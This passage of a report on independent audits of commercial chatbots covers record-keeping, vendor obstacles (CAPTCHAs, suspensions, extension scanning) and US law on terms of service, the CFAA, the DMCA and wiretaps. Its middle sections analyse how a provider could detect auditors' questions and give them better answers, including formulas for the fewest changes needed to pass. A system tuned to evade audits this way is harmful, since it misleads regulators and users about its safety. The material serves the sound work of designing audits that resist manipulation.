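Other people can check an audit only if they know exactly what the auditors did. Besides the prompts, the number of runs and the grading instructions, a report should record the following.

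| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Date | The time of every prompt, so that others can compare it with known updates |
| Account tier | The subscription and the age of the account; Wang and colleagues used ChatGPT Enterprise, which may behave differently from the free version |
| Settings | Memory, chat history, web search, custom instructions and language |
| Location | The country and network from which the auditors sent the prompts |
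| Model label | The name shown, and whether it came from the page, its data or the chatbot's own answer |
| Raw output | The complete saved page as well as the extracted answer |
| Failures | Refusals, unfinished replies, repeated attempts and blocked sessions, and how the auditors counted each |

Raw output is especially useful because others can grade it again if they disagree with the original graders. Auditors who test chatbots with invented users can usually publish it. Donated chats are too private to publish, but auditors who work with them can release their grading software with invented examples.

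## How vendors can block or distort an audit

A chatbot website's ordinary security can block an audit, because a login check that keeps thieves out of users' accounts will also keep out many scripted test accounts. Vendors also act specifically against people who collect data from their pages, as Facebook did when it disabled the accounts of the researchers behind Ad Observer. A vendor could also distort an audit by recognising the test questions and answering them more carefully than other users' questions.

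Each of these accusations needs its own evidence. A log of failed sessions shows that something stopped the auditor, but not why. To show that a vendor was acting against outside collection, the auditor needs a statement from the vendor or evidence that the block affects little besides collection tools. To show that a vendor treats tests differently, the auditor has to compare the test answers with those ordinary users get. Even a clear difference could be accidental, so an accusation of deliberate deception also needs evidence of intent, such as internal documents.

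### Checks on automated use

Many websites ask suspicious visitors to log in again or solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from software. These checks can force researchers to leave a whole product out of a study. *FORGETMENOT* lists "anti-automation defenses" as one reason commercial chatbots are harder to test than systems researchers build themselves, and its team had to exclude Grok because of them. The study therefore reports memory failures for vendors whose websites allowed automated testing but has no results for Grok.

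The checks can also distort the results for products that stay in the study. If CAPTCHAs appear more often for new accounts or for connections from certain countries, those accounts and countries will be underrepresented in the completed runs. A team that compares teenage and adult accounts should therefore report how many runs it lost in each group.

Rate limits mainly slow an audit down. Wang and colleagues paused for two hours whenever a website displayed a notice that they had reached a limit. At their usual pace of 150 prompts every three hours, they could have sent about 100 prompts during each pause. They used 11 accounts, five for ChatGPT and three each for Claude and Gemini. A product can also switch heavy users to a smaller model without showing an error. An auditor who doesn't record the model's name with every answer could mistake the switch for random variation.

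Precautions that make test runs comparable can also make them easy to spot. Wang and colleagues sent everything from one network and started each question in a fresh browser session with no cookies or history. Few ordinary users behave this way. The team acknowledges that a website could still respond to the browser's own characteristics. A vendor that gave suspected bots a cheaper model to save money would distort an audit without intending to.

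### Suspended accounts

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts in the course of public interest research. They withhold the details of most cases to protect the researchers' anonymity. The one case they describe involves Midjourney, an image generator rather than a chatbot. After the artist Reid Southen reported that it had a "visual plagiarism problem", Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. Southen lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and Midjourney's bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. Southen is a co-author of the paper, so this is a first-hand description from one side of the dispute.

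The paper is evidence that chatbot vendors suspended researchers' accounts, but outsiders cannot check what the researchers had typed or whether the vendors knew it was research. A request for instructions to make a weapon looks much the same whoever sends it. The paper dates from March 2024, so it cannot show how vendors behave now. Of the seven companies it compared, only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement at the time, and it found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

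Suspensions skew an audit's results because the most sensitive questions are the most likely to trigger them. An audit that loses accounts halfway through may collect many answers about recipes and few about self-harm. Longpre and colleagues also describe researchers choosing safer topics or delaying their work because they were unsure how a company would react. This evidence comes from informal discussions among people who had done such research, so it leaves out anyone the risk deterred completely. If many researchers avoid the most dangerous topics, published audits will make chatbots look safer than they are.

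### When the page or the export reveals less

A vendor can also reduce the data available to auditors without blocking them. OpenAI removed fields from ChatGPT's search log after Guerra and colleagues reported the log as a possible vulnerability. Without those fields, researchers could no longer check whether a drop in ChatGPT's searching came from a change to the classifier that judges how much searching a question needs. OpenAI kept the queries and links, so the removal looks more like a security fix than an attempt to stop outside research.

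A page redesign is most misleading when it breaks only part of an extension. Suppose a chatbot's medical warnings appear inside its replies until June, when the vendor moves them to a separate, more prominent box. An extension that saves only the replies will keep working, but the warnings will disappear from its data. A careless auditor would then wrongly report that the chatbot had become less safe.

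Studies of donated histories would have similar errors if vendors included less data in their exports. If OpenAI left the memory tool's messages out of its export files, ChatGPT would seem to have stopped saving memories. If it left out the model's name, researchers could no longer compare its retired models.

The purpose of such changes is hard to establish from outside. Vendors often redesign their pages, so a change that disrupts a research tool, as Facebook's did with Citizen Browser, does not prove that the company meant to disrupt it.

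### LinkedIn's search for extensions

A website can also check whether a visitor has a particular extension. In April 2026, Fairlinked, a German association of commercial LinkedIn users, accused Microsoft's LinkedIn of doing this in a report titled "BrowserGate". According to Tom's Hardware's *LinkedIn is spying on you, according to a new 'BrowserGate' security report*, a script on LinkedIn's pages tries to open files belonging to 6,236 Chrome extensions. If a file opens, the visitor has that extension. The script also collects details of the device, such as its memory, screen size and battery status.

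LinkedIn acknowledges looking for extensions, and the technology site BleepingComputer observed the scanning script in its own test. But BleepingComputer confirmed only "part of these claims", as quoted in beSpacific's *LinkedIn secretly scans for 6,000+ Chrome extensions, collects data*. Nobody has independently verified, for example, that LinkedIn sends the data to an outside security company.

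How fast the list grew is also uncertain. Fairlinked counts about 461 products in 2024 and more than 6,000 by February 2026, but Tom's Hardware cites a public code repository that recorded only about 3,000 that February.

LinkedIn says it looks for extensions that copy members' data without consent or otherwise break its terms, and that it does not use the results to infer sensitive information. It also says the report came from someone whose account it had restricted for scraping, the automated copying of data from web pages. A German court refused that person a preliminary injunction. Fairlinked replies, in effect, that the list of extensions is too broad for this purpose, because it includes more than 200 products that compete with LinkedIn's own, as well as grammar checkers and tools for tax professionals.

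Tyler Reguly, a researcher at the security company Fortra, tested about a tenth of the listed extensions for SecurityWeek's *BrowserGate*. Some changed his home page or added bookmarks, and one reopened its own tab whenever he closed it. He noticed that many could scrape data, and he saw no sign of malicious intent by LinkedIn. He also estimated that the script could detect only about 2,000 of the extensions on its list. His test supports LinkedIn's explanation for many of the extensions, but it does not explain why the list includes grammar checkers.

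US courts have not settled whether the scanning is legal. In September 2026 a federal judge threw out two proposed class actions because the plaintiffs had not shown that they had extensions that conveyed private information to LinkedIn (McKay, *LinkedIn Gets 'Browsergate' Proposed Class Actions Thrown Out*, 2026). One plaintiff had not said whether he had any extensions (Pixel Magazine, *LinkedIn ganha em tribunal, mas a extensão do problema fica em aberto*, 2026).

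The technique described in these reports about LinkedIn would also work on a chatbot's page, though the reports are not evidence that any chatbot vendor scans for research tools. A vendor that found a research extension could log the volunteer out, hide some of the data or give different answers. It could also learn who was in the study. Pixel Envy's *Microsoft-Owned LinkedIn Allegedly Fingerprints Visitors and Scans Installed Chrome Extensions* quotes Fairlinked's complaint that LinkedIn can tell who uses an extension, because it already knows each visitor's name, employer and job title. A chatbot vendor knows at least the email address behind most accounts.

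### Why vendors restrict automated access

Vendors have good reasons for some of these defences, such as preventing fraud. LinkedIn sued two software companies in October 2025, alleging that they had created millions of fake accounts to copy members' profiles. LinkedIn said it usually blocked the accounts within hours, but that each could copy hundreds of profiles before then. *LinkedIn wins court order blocking mass scraping of user data* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a judge finalised an agreement in September 2026 requiring the companies to stop. A researcher's test account is also fake, and software that detects fake accounts has no record of the researcher's ethics approval.

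Chatbot accounts hold private conversations, so a vendor also has to worry about criminals logging in as someone else. Some websites go as far as inspecting visitors' devices to detect this. According to Tom's Hardware, eBay was checking in 2021 for remote-access software, which fraudsters can use to control a victim's computer. The script it used later turned up on the websites of Citibank and TD Bank.

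A competitor can also use a chatbot's answers to train its own model, which is much cheaper than developing one from scratch. It would send a great many varied questions through several accounts and save every answer. A large audit looks much the same to the vendor, at least until the auditor publishes, so even a vendor that has no objection to audits can reasonably limit bulk collection.

Server load is a weaker reason for blocking a single study. Wang and colleagues put ChatGPT's traffic at billions of prompts a day. They sent each system 7,290 prompts over a period of weeks, which is less than 0.001 per cent of ChatGPT's traffic for one day. Load is a stronger reason for blocking thousands of automated visitors at once, and a vendor may not be able to tell which of them is a small, careful study.

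Users' privacy is a strong reason to restrict extensions. A vendor that detected and blocked Urban VPN's secret copying of chats would have protected its users, although the same block might also have stopped a university's extension. Privacy is a much weaker reason to suspend test accounts like those in *FORGETMENOT*, where all the personal details belonged to invented people.

### How Meta cleaned up regulators' searches

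The clearest case of a company tailoring what investigators would find is Meta's handling of its Ad Library, the public database of advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to a Reuters investigation based on Meta's internal documents (Carrier Management, 2025), Japanese regulators were using the library in 2024 to see how many scam advertisements Meta was running. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find such advertisements, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted what looked fraudulent. The aim stated in the documents was to make the material "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Eventually the staff went days at a time without finding a scam advertisement, and a prominent Japanese legislator said publicly that the number was falling.

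Meta later built keyword lists for other countries, "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". A spokesperson replied that this was not misleading, because Meta removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. The removals did stop people in Japan from losing money to those particular advertisements. But the regulators were using their searches as a sample of everything on the platform, and once Meta had removed the advertisements those searches would find, the results no longer represented the rest.

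A chatbot vendor could do something similar with the prompts from a published audit. If an audit finds that a chatbot gives the wrong registration deadline for one district in Michigan, the vendor could correct that answer and leave the same error in place for other districts. A repeat of the audit would show a large improvement. Auditors can check for this by keeping some questions unpublished and seeing whether the answers to those improve too.

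Evidence of intent sets the Meta case apart. From outside, the regulators could see only that the scams were disappearing, which would also have happened in an honest clean-up.

### Passing an audit by changing two answers

Until regulators exposed it in 2015, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. A chatbot vendor that could recognise an auditor's questions could likewise give auditors better answers than ordinary users get.

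Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculated how little a company would have to change. Their model covers systems that make yes-or-no decisions about people in two groups, and the audit fails if the share of yes answers differs too much between the groups. The smallest number of answers the company has to change is:

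(real gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group, rounded up

A chatbot fits this model if the auditor scores each reply as yes or no. Suppose an audit asks 400 health questions, 200 from men's accounts and 200 from women's. The chatbot recommends a doctor to 71% of the men and 60% of the women, a gap of 11 percentage points, and the auditor permits a gap of 10. The vendor has to change (0.11 − 0.10) × 200 = 2 answers to pass, and could remove the gap by changing 22.

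The auditor can include check questions, for which it already knows how the system answers ordinary users. If the vendor changes m of the n answers, and the auditor has included k check questions, the chance of catching at least one changed answer is:

1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ

Here q is the probability that the vendor fails to recognise a check question. Even if the vendor never recognises one (q = 1), 20 check questions would have only about a 10% chance of exposing a vendor that changed two of the 400 answers, and about a 68% chance of exposing one that changed 22.

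These figures are too optimistic for a chatbot, because its answers vary even without tampering. Wang and colleagues measured 94.8% test–retest agreement on the websites. At that rate, about 21 of 400 scores would differ between two runs of a product that nobody had tampered with, and an auditor could not pick out two altered answers among them.

Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the audit inside a larger set of questions. The company has to answer all of them, and a cryptographic method lets the auditor retrieve only the answers it needs without revealing which ones they are. If the 400 questions are hidden among 4,000, the company can no longer focus on those 400. By the same formula, it would have to change at least 20 answers to reduce the gap by one point across the whole set, and more to be confident that the hidden 400 would pass. The method needs the company's cooperation, which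 a regulator could require but a journalist with a ChatGPT account could not.

### What the auditor knows and the vendor does not

An auditor who independently knows what good answers look like is harder to deceive, provided the vendor doesn't know the same thing. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proves that a company can always choose a set of answers that looks both fair and honest if it knows which answers the auditor would accept as plausible. Public test questions with public answers therefore offer no protection against a vendor determined to cheat.

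The team then tested how much unfairness a company could hide from an auditor who kept the correct answers private. Models had to predict from census records whether someone had a job, or recognise features such as a smile in photographs of celebrities. The simulated company could conceal differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between two groups. Increasing the audit from 100 questions to 5,000 solved the problem only for recognising smiles. Unmanipulated models make few mistakes on that easy task, so a manipulated one stands out. On the harder tasks, the company could pass off its changes as ordinary errors.

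For chatbots, this suggests that auditors are more likely to catch manipulation with questions that have a clear answer, such as the date of an election. Manipulation would be much harder to catch in judgements about flattery, where human graders often disagree.

The experiments assume that the company receives all the questions at once and knows they come from an auditor. User-side audits usually meet neither condition, because auditors send questions one at a time and don't have to identify themselves. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) also considers a company that shows the auditor a fair model and replaces it after the audit. User-side auditors can test the chatbot again later, which helps them detect the switch.

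### Comparing test accounts with ordinary users

Researchers discovered that Volkswagen cars polluted more on the road than in the official test by measuring their exhaust on the road. Repeating the official test would not have revealed the difference. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) show mathematically that the same problem arises when a company gives auditors a special API. If the API is the auditor's only source, no number of questions will reveal whether ordinary users get the same answers. They suggest using the public website as a second source.

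Researchers simulated a system that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000, with one version for ordinary users and another for auditors. The users' version gave women a favourable result only 24% as often as men, below the 80% that the audit required. The auditors' version changed enough of the women's results to pass. By comparing the two versions on 127 of its 750 questions, the auditor detected the deception 70% of the time.

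The comparison does not have to be perfect, but the auditor has to know how often the two sources would disagree if the company were honest. The company must not supply that figure, because it could exaggerate the normal rate of disagreement to hide its changes. A chatbot's API and website often disagree for reasons unrelated to the audit, so a difference between them is poor evidence of cheating. Comparing two groups of accounts on the same website works better.

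The website is also useful as a second source only if the vendor does not recognise the auditor there. Real users' conversations are valuable because a vendor cannot have prepared its answers for a study that did not yet exist when the users asked their questions. Donated histories can therefore show whether normal use produces serious failures that never appear in test accounts, although the donors' questions will also differ from the auditor's.

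For a closer comparison, volunteers could enter the auditor's prompts in their own accounts during the same hours as the test accounts, with memory switched off in both. If the chatbot recommended a doctor in 90% of answers to 30 test accounts but only 70% of answers to 300 volunteers, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. The auditor would still have to rule out differences in subscription, location and account age, for example by adding new accounts that volunteers had opened themselves. If the difference remained, the auditor could report that test accounts got better answers, but would need something like Meta's internal documents to show that the vendor had planned it.

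## Terms of service and United States law

A vendor that cannot block an audit can still threaten to sue the auditor. AlgorithmWatch ended its Instagram project because it could not risk a lawsuit. In the United States, even defendants who win usually pay their own lawyers.

Four kinds of United States law matter most to auditors, and an audit can comply with one while breaking another. For example, a university that saves volunteers' chats with their permission is probably not breaking anti-hacking law, but the volunteers may be breaking their contracts with OpenAI.

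| Source of liability | What it forbids | Who can bring a case |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Anything the user agreed not to do when accepting the terms of service | The vendor |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal hacking law | Entering a computer, or part of one, without authorization | Federal prosecutors, or a company with at least $5,000 in losses |
| Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) | Getting round technology that controls access to copyrighted work | Anyone the act injures; prosecutors, if it was wilful and for profit |
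| Wiretap and state privacy law | Recording messages or collecting personal data without the required consent | Often the people affected, or the state |

### What the vendors forbid

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid individual users to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output", where "Output" means the chatbot's replies. They also forbid trying to discover the underlying components of OpenAI's systems, which probably rules out extracting a system prompt. Users must give accurate information when they register, so opening an account as an invented teenager breaks the terms. Separate terms apply in most of Europe.

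Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) prohibit scraping and using Claude "through automated or non-human means", unless the user has an API key or explicit permission. A script that only sends prompts and saves nothing would therefore break Anthropic's rule, while OpenAI's extraction clause applies only to extracting data. Users of Claude must be at least 18, so the terms do not allow a test account presented as a teenager's.

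Another Anthropic clause forbids conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to any detriment, including harm to its reputation. Read literally, this could cover an accurate audit with embarrassing results. A court might refuse to apply it that way, but Anthropic could still cite the clause as a reason to close an auditor's account.

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. All five prohibited abuse of the platform, which often included breaching a chatbot's safeguards or getting round a ban. Anthropic had the most detailed rules. Google's were spread over several documents, so it was hard to tell which applied to Gemini. The vendors also chose different places to settle disputes, with xAI naming Texas and DeepSeek naming Hangzhou, China.

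The comparison focuses on what people may use chatbots for and omits the clauses on automated extraction. Google's general terms, as revised in May 2024, were narrower than OpenAI's on this point. They prohibited automated access that ignores the machine-readable instructions on Google's pages, such as robots.txt files that tell software which pages to avoid.

Business customers have different contracts. OpenAI's *Business terms*, which govern both the API and ChatGPT Enterprise, forbid extracting data except as permitted through the APIs. A researcher with a business account can therefore send thousands of questions through the API without breaking this clause, but not through the website. This gives auditors a reason to use the API, even though they learn less there about what ordinary users see.

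### Four ways to save a chat

OpenAI's extraction clause covers only automatic extraction, so it doesn't apply when a user copies a ChatGPT conversation by hand and emails it to a researcher. It also doesn't apply to the research assistants in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, who copied messages to and from the website by hand.

If Anna installs an extension that saves her chats, the literal wording probably applies, because a program extracts the output. She could reasonably argue that she wrote the questions herself and that her browser had already copied the replies to her computer to display them. A clause that forbids any program from saving them would also forbid the browser's own "save page" command. It is uncertain which reading a court would choose. Anthropic's ban on automated access fits an extension less well, since Anna is still the one using Claude, but its ban on harvesting data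 comes closer to covering it.

An official export is the safest of the four. OpenAI built the export tool, so it could hardly call using it a breach of its terms, and in Europe users also have a legal right to a copy of their data. Anna has to download the file herself rather than give researchers her password, because both OpenAI and Anthropic forbid users to share their login details.

A script that submits 7,000 questions to the website and saves the answers breaks both companies' terms unless the auditor has permission. Many automated audits collect answers this way. Opening extra accounts to ask more questions than one account allows may also break OpenAI's rule against circumventing rate limits.

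OpenAI's terms also assign to the user any rights the company has in the replies. The assignment may transfer very little, because US copyright law protects only human authorship. But it helps Anna if OpenAI objects to what she does with a saved conversation, such as giving it to a university, though it helps less if OpenAI objects to how she saved it. Anthropic assigns its rights only to users who comply with its terms, so someone who scrapes Claude may have no claim to the replies.

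The most likely penalty for breaking the terms of service is losing the account. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective 20 November, warn that people who circumvent its rules or safeguards may lose access. OpenAI requires private arbitration for most disputes with users, but either side can still ask a court to stop unauthorized use of the service.

Volunteers also face a financial risk, because Anthropic's consumer terms require users to cover losses that arise from their breach. OpenAI's consumer terms require this only of businesses and organisations, which would presumably include a university. Researchers should explain these terms before anyone installs their extension, because volunteers are risking their own accounts.

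### When breaking the terms is not hacking

The CFAA worries researchers more than contract law does because breaking it can be a crime. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that a company suing under the act must show that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or beyond what was authorized, and obtained information by doing so. The company must also show at least $5,000 of loss within a year. That threshold can be easy to reach, because courts have counted the time employees spend investigating.

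For years it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms counted as unauthorized access. Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios, who co-wrote *Auditing Algorithms*, sued over the question with other researchers and a news organisation. Some of the researchers wanted to create fake profiles on job sites to test for discrimination, and they feared prosecution. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal trial judge in Washington decided that breaking a consumer website's terms is not by itself a crime under the CFAA. That made the planned research legal under the act, so he dismissed the case as moot. Of these cases, this one comes closest to approving scripted test accounts, but other courts do not have to follow the decision.

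A year later, the Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA nationwide in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to search for his work. The Court held that he had not broken the CFAA, because a person exceeds authorized access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to him, such as particular files or folders, not by using permitted access for a bad purpose. The Court described the test as whether the gates are up or down.

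On this reading, an auditor who logs in to ChatGPT normally and asks questions that its terms forbid has probably not hacked anything. But the Court left open whether a contract can block access in the legal sense, or only a technical barrier can. A vendor could still argue that its ban on scripts puts the chat page off limits to auditors who use them.

### Why a login matters

The best-known rulings in favour of scraping concern pages that anyone can open. LinkedIn told hiQ, an analytics company, to stop copying public LinkedIn profiles. In April 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that copying public pages probably did not break the CFAA, because they have no access restriction to bypass.

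LinkedIn still won in the end. In November 2022 the trial judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake accounts. A month later hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn. The judgment also recorded hiQ's liability under the CFAA for using fake accounts to reach password-protected pages. Because hiQ agreed to that part in a settlement, it carries much less weight as precedent than the appeals court's ruling, but it is an unwelcome example for anyone planning an audit with fake accounts.

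*Meta v. Bright Data* (2024) was a contract dispute with a company that sells scraped data, including public material from Facebook and Instagram. A California judge ruled that Meta's terms restricted what people did as users of its services and did not prohibit scraping public pages while logged out. Meta dropped the rest of the case the following month. The ruling is little help to someone who logs in to a chatbot, because she is using an account and is subject to the terms.

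In *X v. Bright Data* (2024), a different California judge rejected another claim against Bright Data. X did not own the copyright in its users' public posts, and the judge held that using its terms to control who could copy them conflicted with federal copyright law. He later allowed X to pursue narrower claims about harm to its servers.

This reasoning could help users of ChatGPT, because OpenAI does not claim to own the replies either. If a court followed the reasoning, OpenAI might be unable to use a contract to stop Anna copying text that the company had assigned to her. The argument is weaker for a script than for an extension that saves existing replies. A script makes OpenAI's servers produce thousands of new replies, so OpenAI could say that it was protecting its computers rather than controlling the text.

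Even an audit run from logged-out sessions cannot simply rely on the rulings about scraping public pages. ChatGPT can be used without an account, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used it that way for their shopping questions. But each answer is still written for that visitor and does not appear on a page that others can open. OpenAI's terms also apply to anyone who uses the service, though whether they bind a visitor who never clicked "agree" may depend on how clearly the page displayed them.

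### Software inside a user's own account

A research extension works inside another person's account with their permission. For a long time, the leading case on this kind of access, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), was discouraging. Power Ventures collected people's social media accounts in one place, using login details that the users had supplied. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held that Facebook could revoke the company's access even though the users had agreed to it, and that continuing after Facebook's letter telling it to stop was unauthorized access.

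A closer comparison is *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), about a company that paid people to install an extension to collect Facebook advertisements. A trial judge in California held that copying data after Facebook had sent it to the user's browser was not access to Facebook's computers. He also found that BrandTotal had broken Facebook's terms, the same ground Facebook had used against the makers of Ad Observer.

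The newest case involves Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for the user. Amazon sued in November 2025 and won an order in March 2026 barring the assistant from its customers' accounts. The Ninth Circuit paused the order within days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), and threw it out on 4 August.

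The decision depended on how the assistant works. Comet runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser would. The assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others stated in a brief that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, and the court found this consistent with both sides' descriptions. It concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. Perplexity was therefore unlikely to be liable under the CFAA or a similar California law.

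The court also worried that, under Amazon's theory, people who used such a tool might themselves be committing a crime. Judges are supposed to read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour.

A recording extension has a stronger case than Comet because it doesn't have to click anything, though it also runs on the user's computer and sends copies of pages elsewhere. If the court's reasoning applies, a university that receives Anna's chats through an extension has not accessed OpenAI's computers. A system that takes her password and logs in from the university's server looks much more like Power Ventures. This is a practical reason, besides privacy, to keep the software on the volunteer's device.

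The ruling has three limits for auditors. First, McCarthy (2026) emphasises in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the court confined it to the CFAA and the facts before it. Second, in comments on that article, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that a software maker that does too much for its users may become the one accessing the site, though how much is too much is undefined. Third, the court did not say who is authorized. Researchers who run a script through accounts they opened themselves are plainly the users, so the only question is whether the vendor has barred them. Continuing with new accounts after a ban or a warning letter is therefore much riskier than running the first test.

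The court also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. On 10 September it rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep the assistant out (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed a new version of its complaint and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. It had also begun blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, and showing users a notice that an unauthorized AI agent violated the conditions they had accepted. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law. A chatbot vendor that objected to a research extension could do the same.

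### Suing over what a report found

A company may object less to how researchers collected data than to what they published. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that hate speech was spreading on X. X sued the group in 2023 over scraping and access to a commercial data tool, and sought millions of dollars in damages for the loss of advertisers. It did not sue for defamation, which would have put the accuracy of the reports in question.

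A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024 under a California law against lawsuits that punish people for speaking on public issues. He concluded that X was trying to punish the group for its speech and could not use a contract claim to recover its losses from the published criticism. X appealed.

Under the ruling, a vendor might recover the cost of dealing with a script that overloaded its servers. If customers left after a newspaper reported that the vendor's chatbot gave the wrong voting deadline, the vendor would have more trouble recovering that loss from the newspaper. An auditor could also cite the ruling if a vendor sued her under a clause about reputational harm, although the vendor could still use the clause to close her account. Some states lack a law as protective as California's.

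### Digital locks and jailbreaks

Section 1201 was written mainly to protect films, music and software from copying. It could matter to an audit if a login, a CAPTCHA or a safety filter counts as a technical measure that controls access to copyrighted work. Solving a CAPTCHA with software seems to carry the most legal risk. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a chatbot's safety rules, is harder to bring under Section 1201 because it is only words typed into the ordinary text box.

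Every three years the US Copyright Office considers exemptions to Section 1201. Researchers asked for one that would let them investigate bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Office recommended against it in October 2024, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, followed the recommendation. The Office accepted that the research was important, but said the problems researchers described came from the companies' control of their platforms, not from Section 1201. An exemption would not have stopped a vendor from closing an account. The Office suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act.

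The reasoning behind the refusal offers researchers some reassurance. If account bans have little to do with Section 1201, researchers who face them may not be violating that section. But this reasoning does not rule out a lawsuit, and the existing exemption for good-faith security research does not clearly cover a study of whether a chatbot flatters its users.

### Who has to agree to a recording

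Federal wiretap law allows someone to record a conversation if one party agrees, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a similar wrong. Anna's consent is therefore usually enough for an extension that saves her chats. California's law generally requires everyone's consent, and it is unclear who the other party is in a chatbot conversation. If it is OpenAI, a researcher might need OpenAI's consent too. The counterargument is that OpenAI sent the reply to Anna, who is free to show it to anyone.

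The way an extension records chats may also matter, because wiretap law concerns messages captured in transit. An extension that copies text from the finished page does so after the message has arrived, while one that reads the data stream comes closer to interception. Exporting a chat history involves no interception, because OpenAI retrieves the conversations from storage. A cautious team with volunteers in California would copy text from the page and get written consent, even though it would then lose data such as ChatGPT's search log.

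None of this does much to protect Anna's friend Marta, whose pregnancy and medication came up in the chat. Wiretap law protects only the people who take part in a conversation. State privacy law may not help her either. California's main privacy act applies to larger for-profit businesses, so it usually doesn't cover universities and non-profit newsrooms. Washington State's health privacy law has no general exemption for non-profits, but it exempts much research conducted under the federal rules on human subjects. The research team's ethics board may protect her better than any of these laws.

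Wiretap law is a smaller problem for traffic inspection, since the auditor records only what her own browser sends. It may pose a greater risk to the vendors. People in California have sued websites under the state's wiretap law because the sites' trackers passed their communications to other companies, and several teams found chatbot sites doing the same.

### A promise not to sue

Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI companies remove much of this uncertainty by adopting a legal and technical safe harbor for good-faith research. Researchers would qualify by following set rules, such as respecting users' privacy, not disrupting the service and reporting flaws promptly.

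In the legal half, the company promises not to sue. It treats the research as authorized under the CFAA, gives up claims under the DMCA and waives any terms of service that would forbid the work. If somebody else sues the researcher, the company takes steps to make it known that the research was in good faith. But the company cannot promise protection from prosecution. Since 2022, Department of Justice policy has been that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research, but the policy defines this as testing for security flaws, so an audit of political bias may fall outside it.

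Under the technical half, which protects accounts, the company makes reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers, offers an independent review of access requests, and restores accounts it suspended by mistake. To spread the work of vetting, Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits approve researchers and take responsibility for any misuse.

Criminals could claim to be researchers, so the proposal bases protection on what people did rather than who they are. Someone who asked for bomb-making instructions and then sold them would have broken the rules and lost the protection. This approach works better for lawsuits, where a court can look back at the evidence, than for account suspensions, where the vendor has to decide quickly whether a dangerous-looking prompt is research. Longpre and colleagues admit that telling research from misuse is the main difficulty.

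Advance approval creates another problem for user-side audits. Longpre and colleagues suggest giving approved organisations API keys that the vendor can trace to them, but researchers cannot test the website with an API key. Approved accounts on the website would solve that, but the vendor would then know exactly which users are auditors and could give them better answers. Reviewing suspensions afterwards avoids this, because researchers have to identify themselves only if their accounts are suspended.

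The disclosure rules also suit security flaws better than wrong answers. Researchers would keep some details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, after reporting a problem. If an auditor reported on 1 October 2026 that a chatbot was giving false voting deadlines, a 90-day delay would last until 30 December, eight weeks after the midterm elections. Companies would need to shorten or waive the delay for errors that the public can avoid only by knowing about them.

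The protection a safe harbor offers also depends on who decides whether research was in good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic both had policies protecting some security research, but each kept the right to make that decision itself. Longpre and colleagues regard this as the most important condition to change, since a company could otherwise withdraw protection from a study it disliked.

Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbor to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, but left the exact scope unclear. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published a safe harbor template for AI research that its clients can adopt. These commitments are easier to apply to an academic who tests a chatbot's safeguards than to a journalist who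 collects its answers about an election.

The ordinary terms of service have changed less. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's list of prohibited uses contains an exception for research. In January 2026, Davidson and colleagues were still asking for a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research with ethical oversight. It would be most useful if it also covered volunteers, who now take on the contractual risk of an extension study without the legal advice that a university can give its staff.

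## What European law gives researchers

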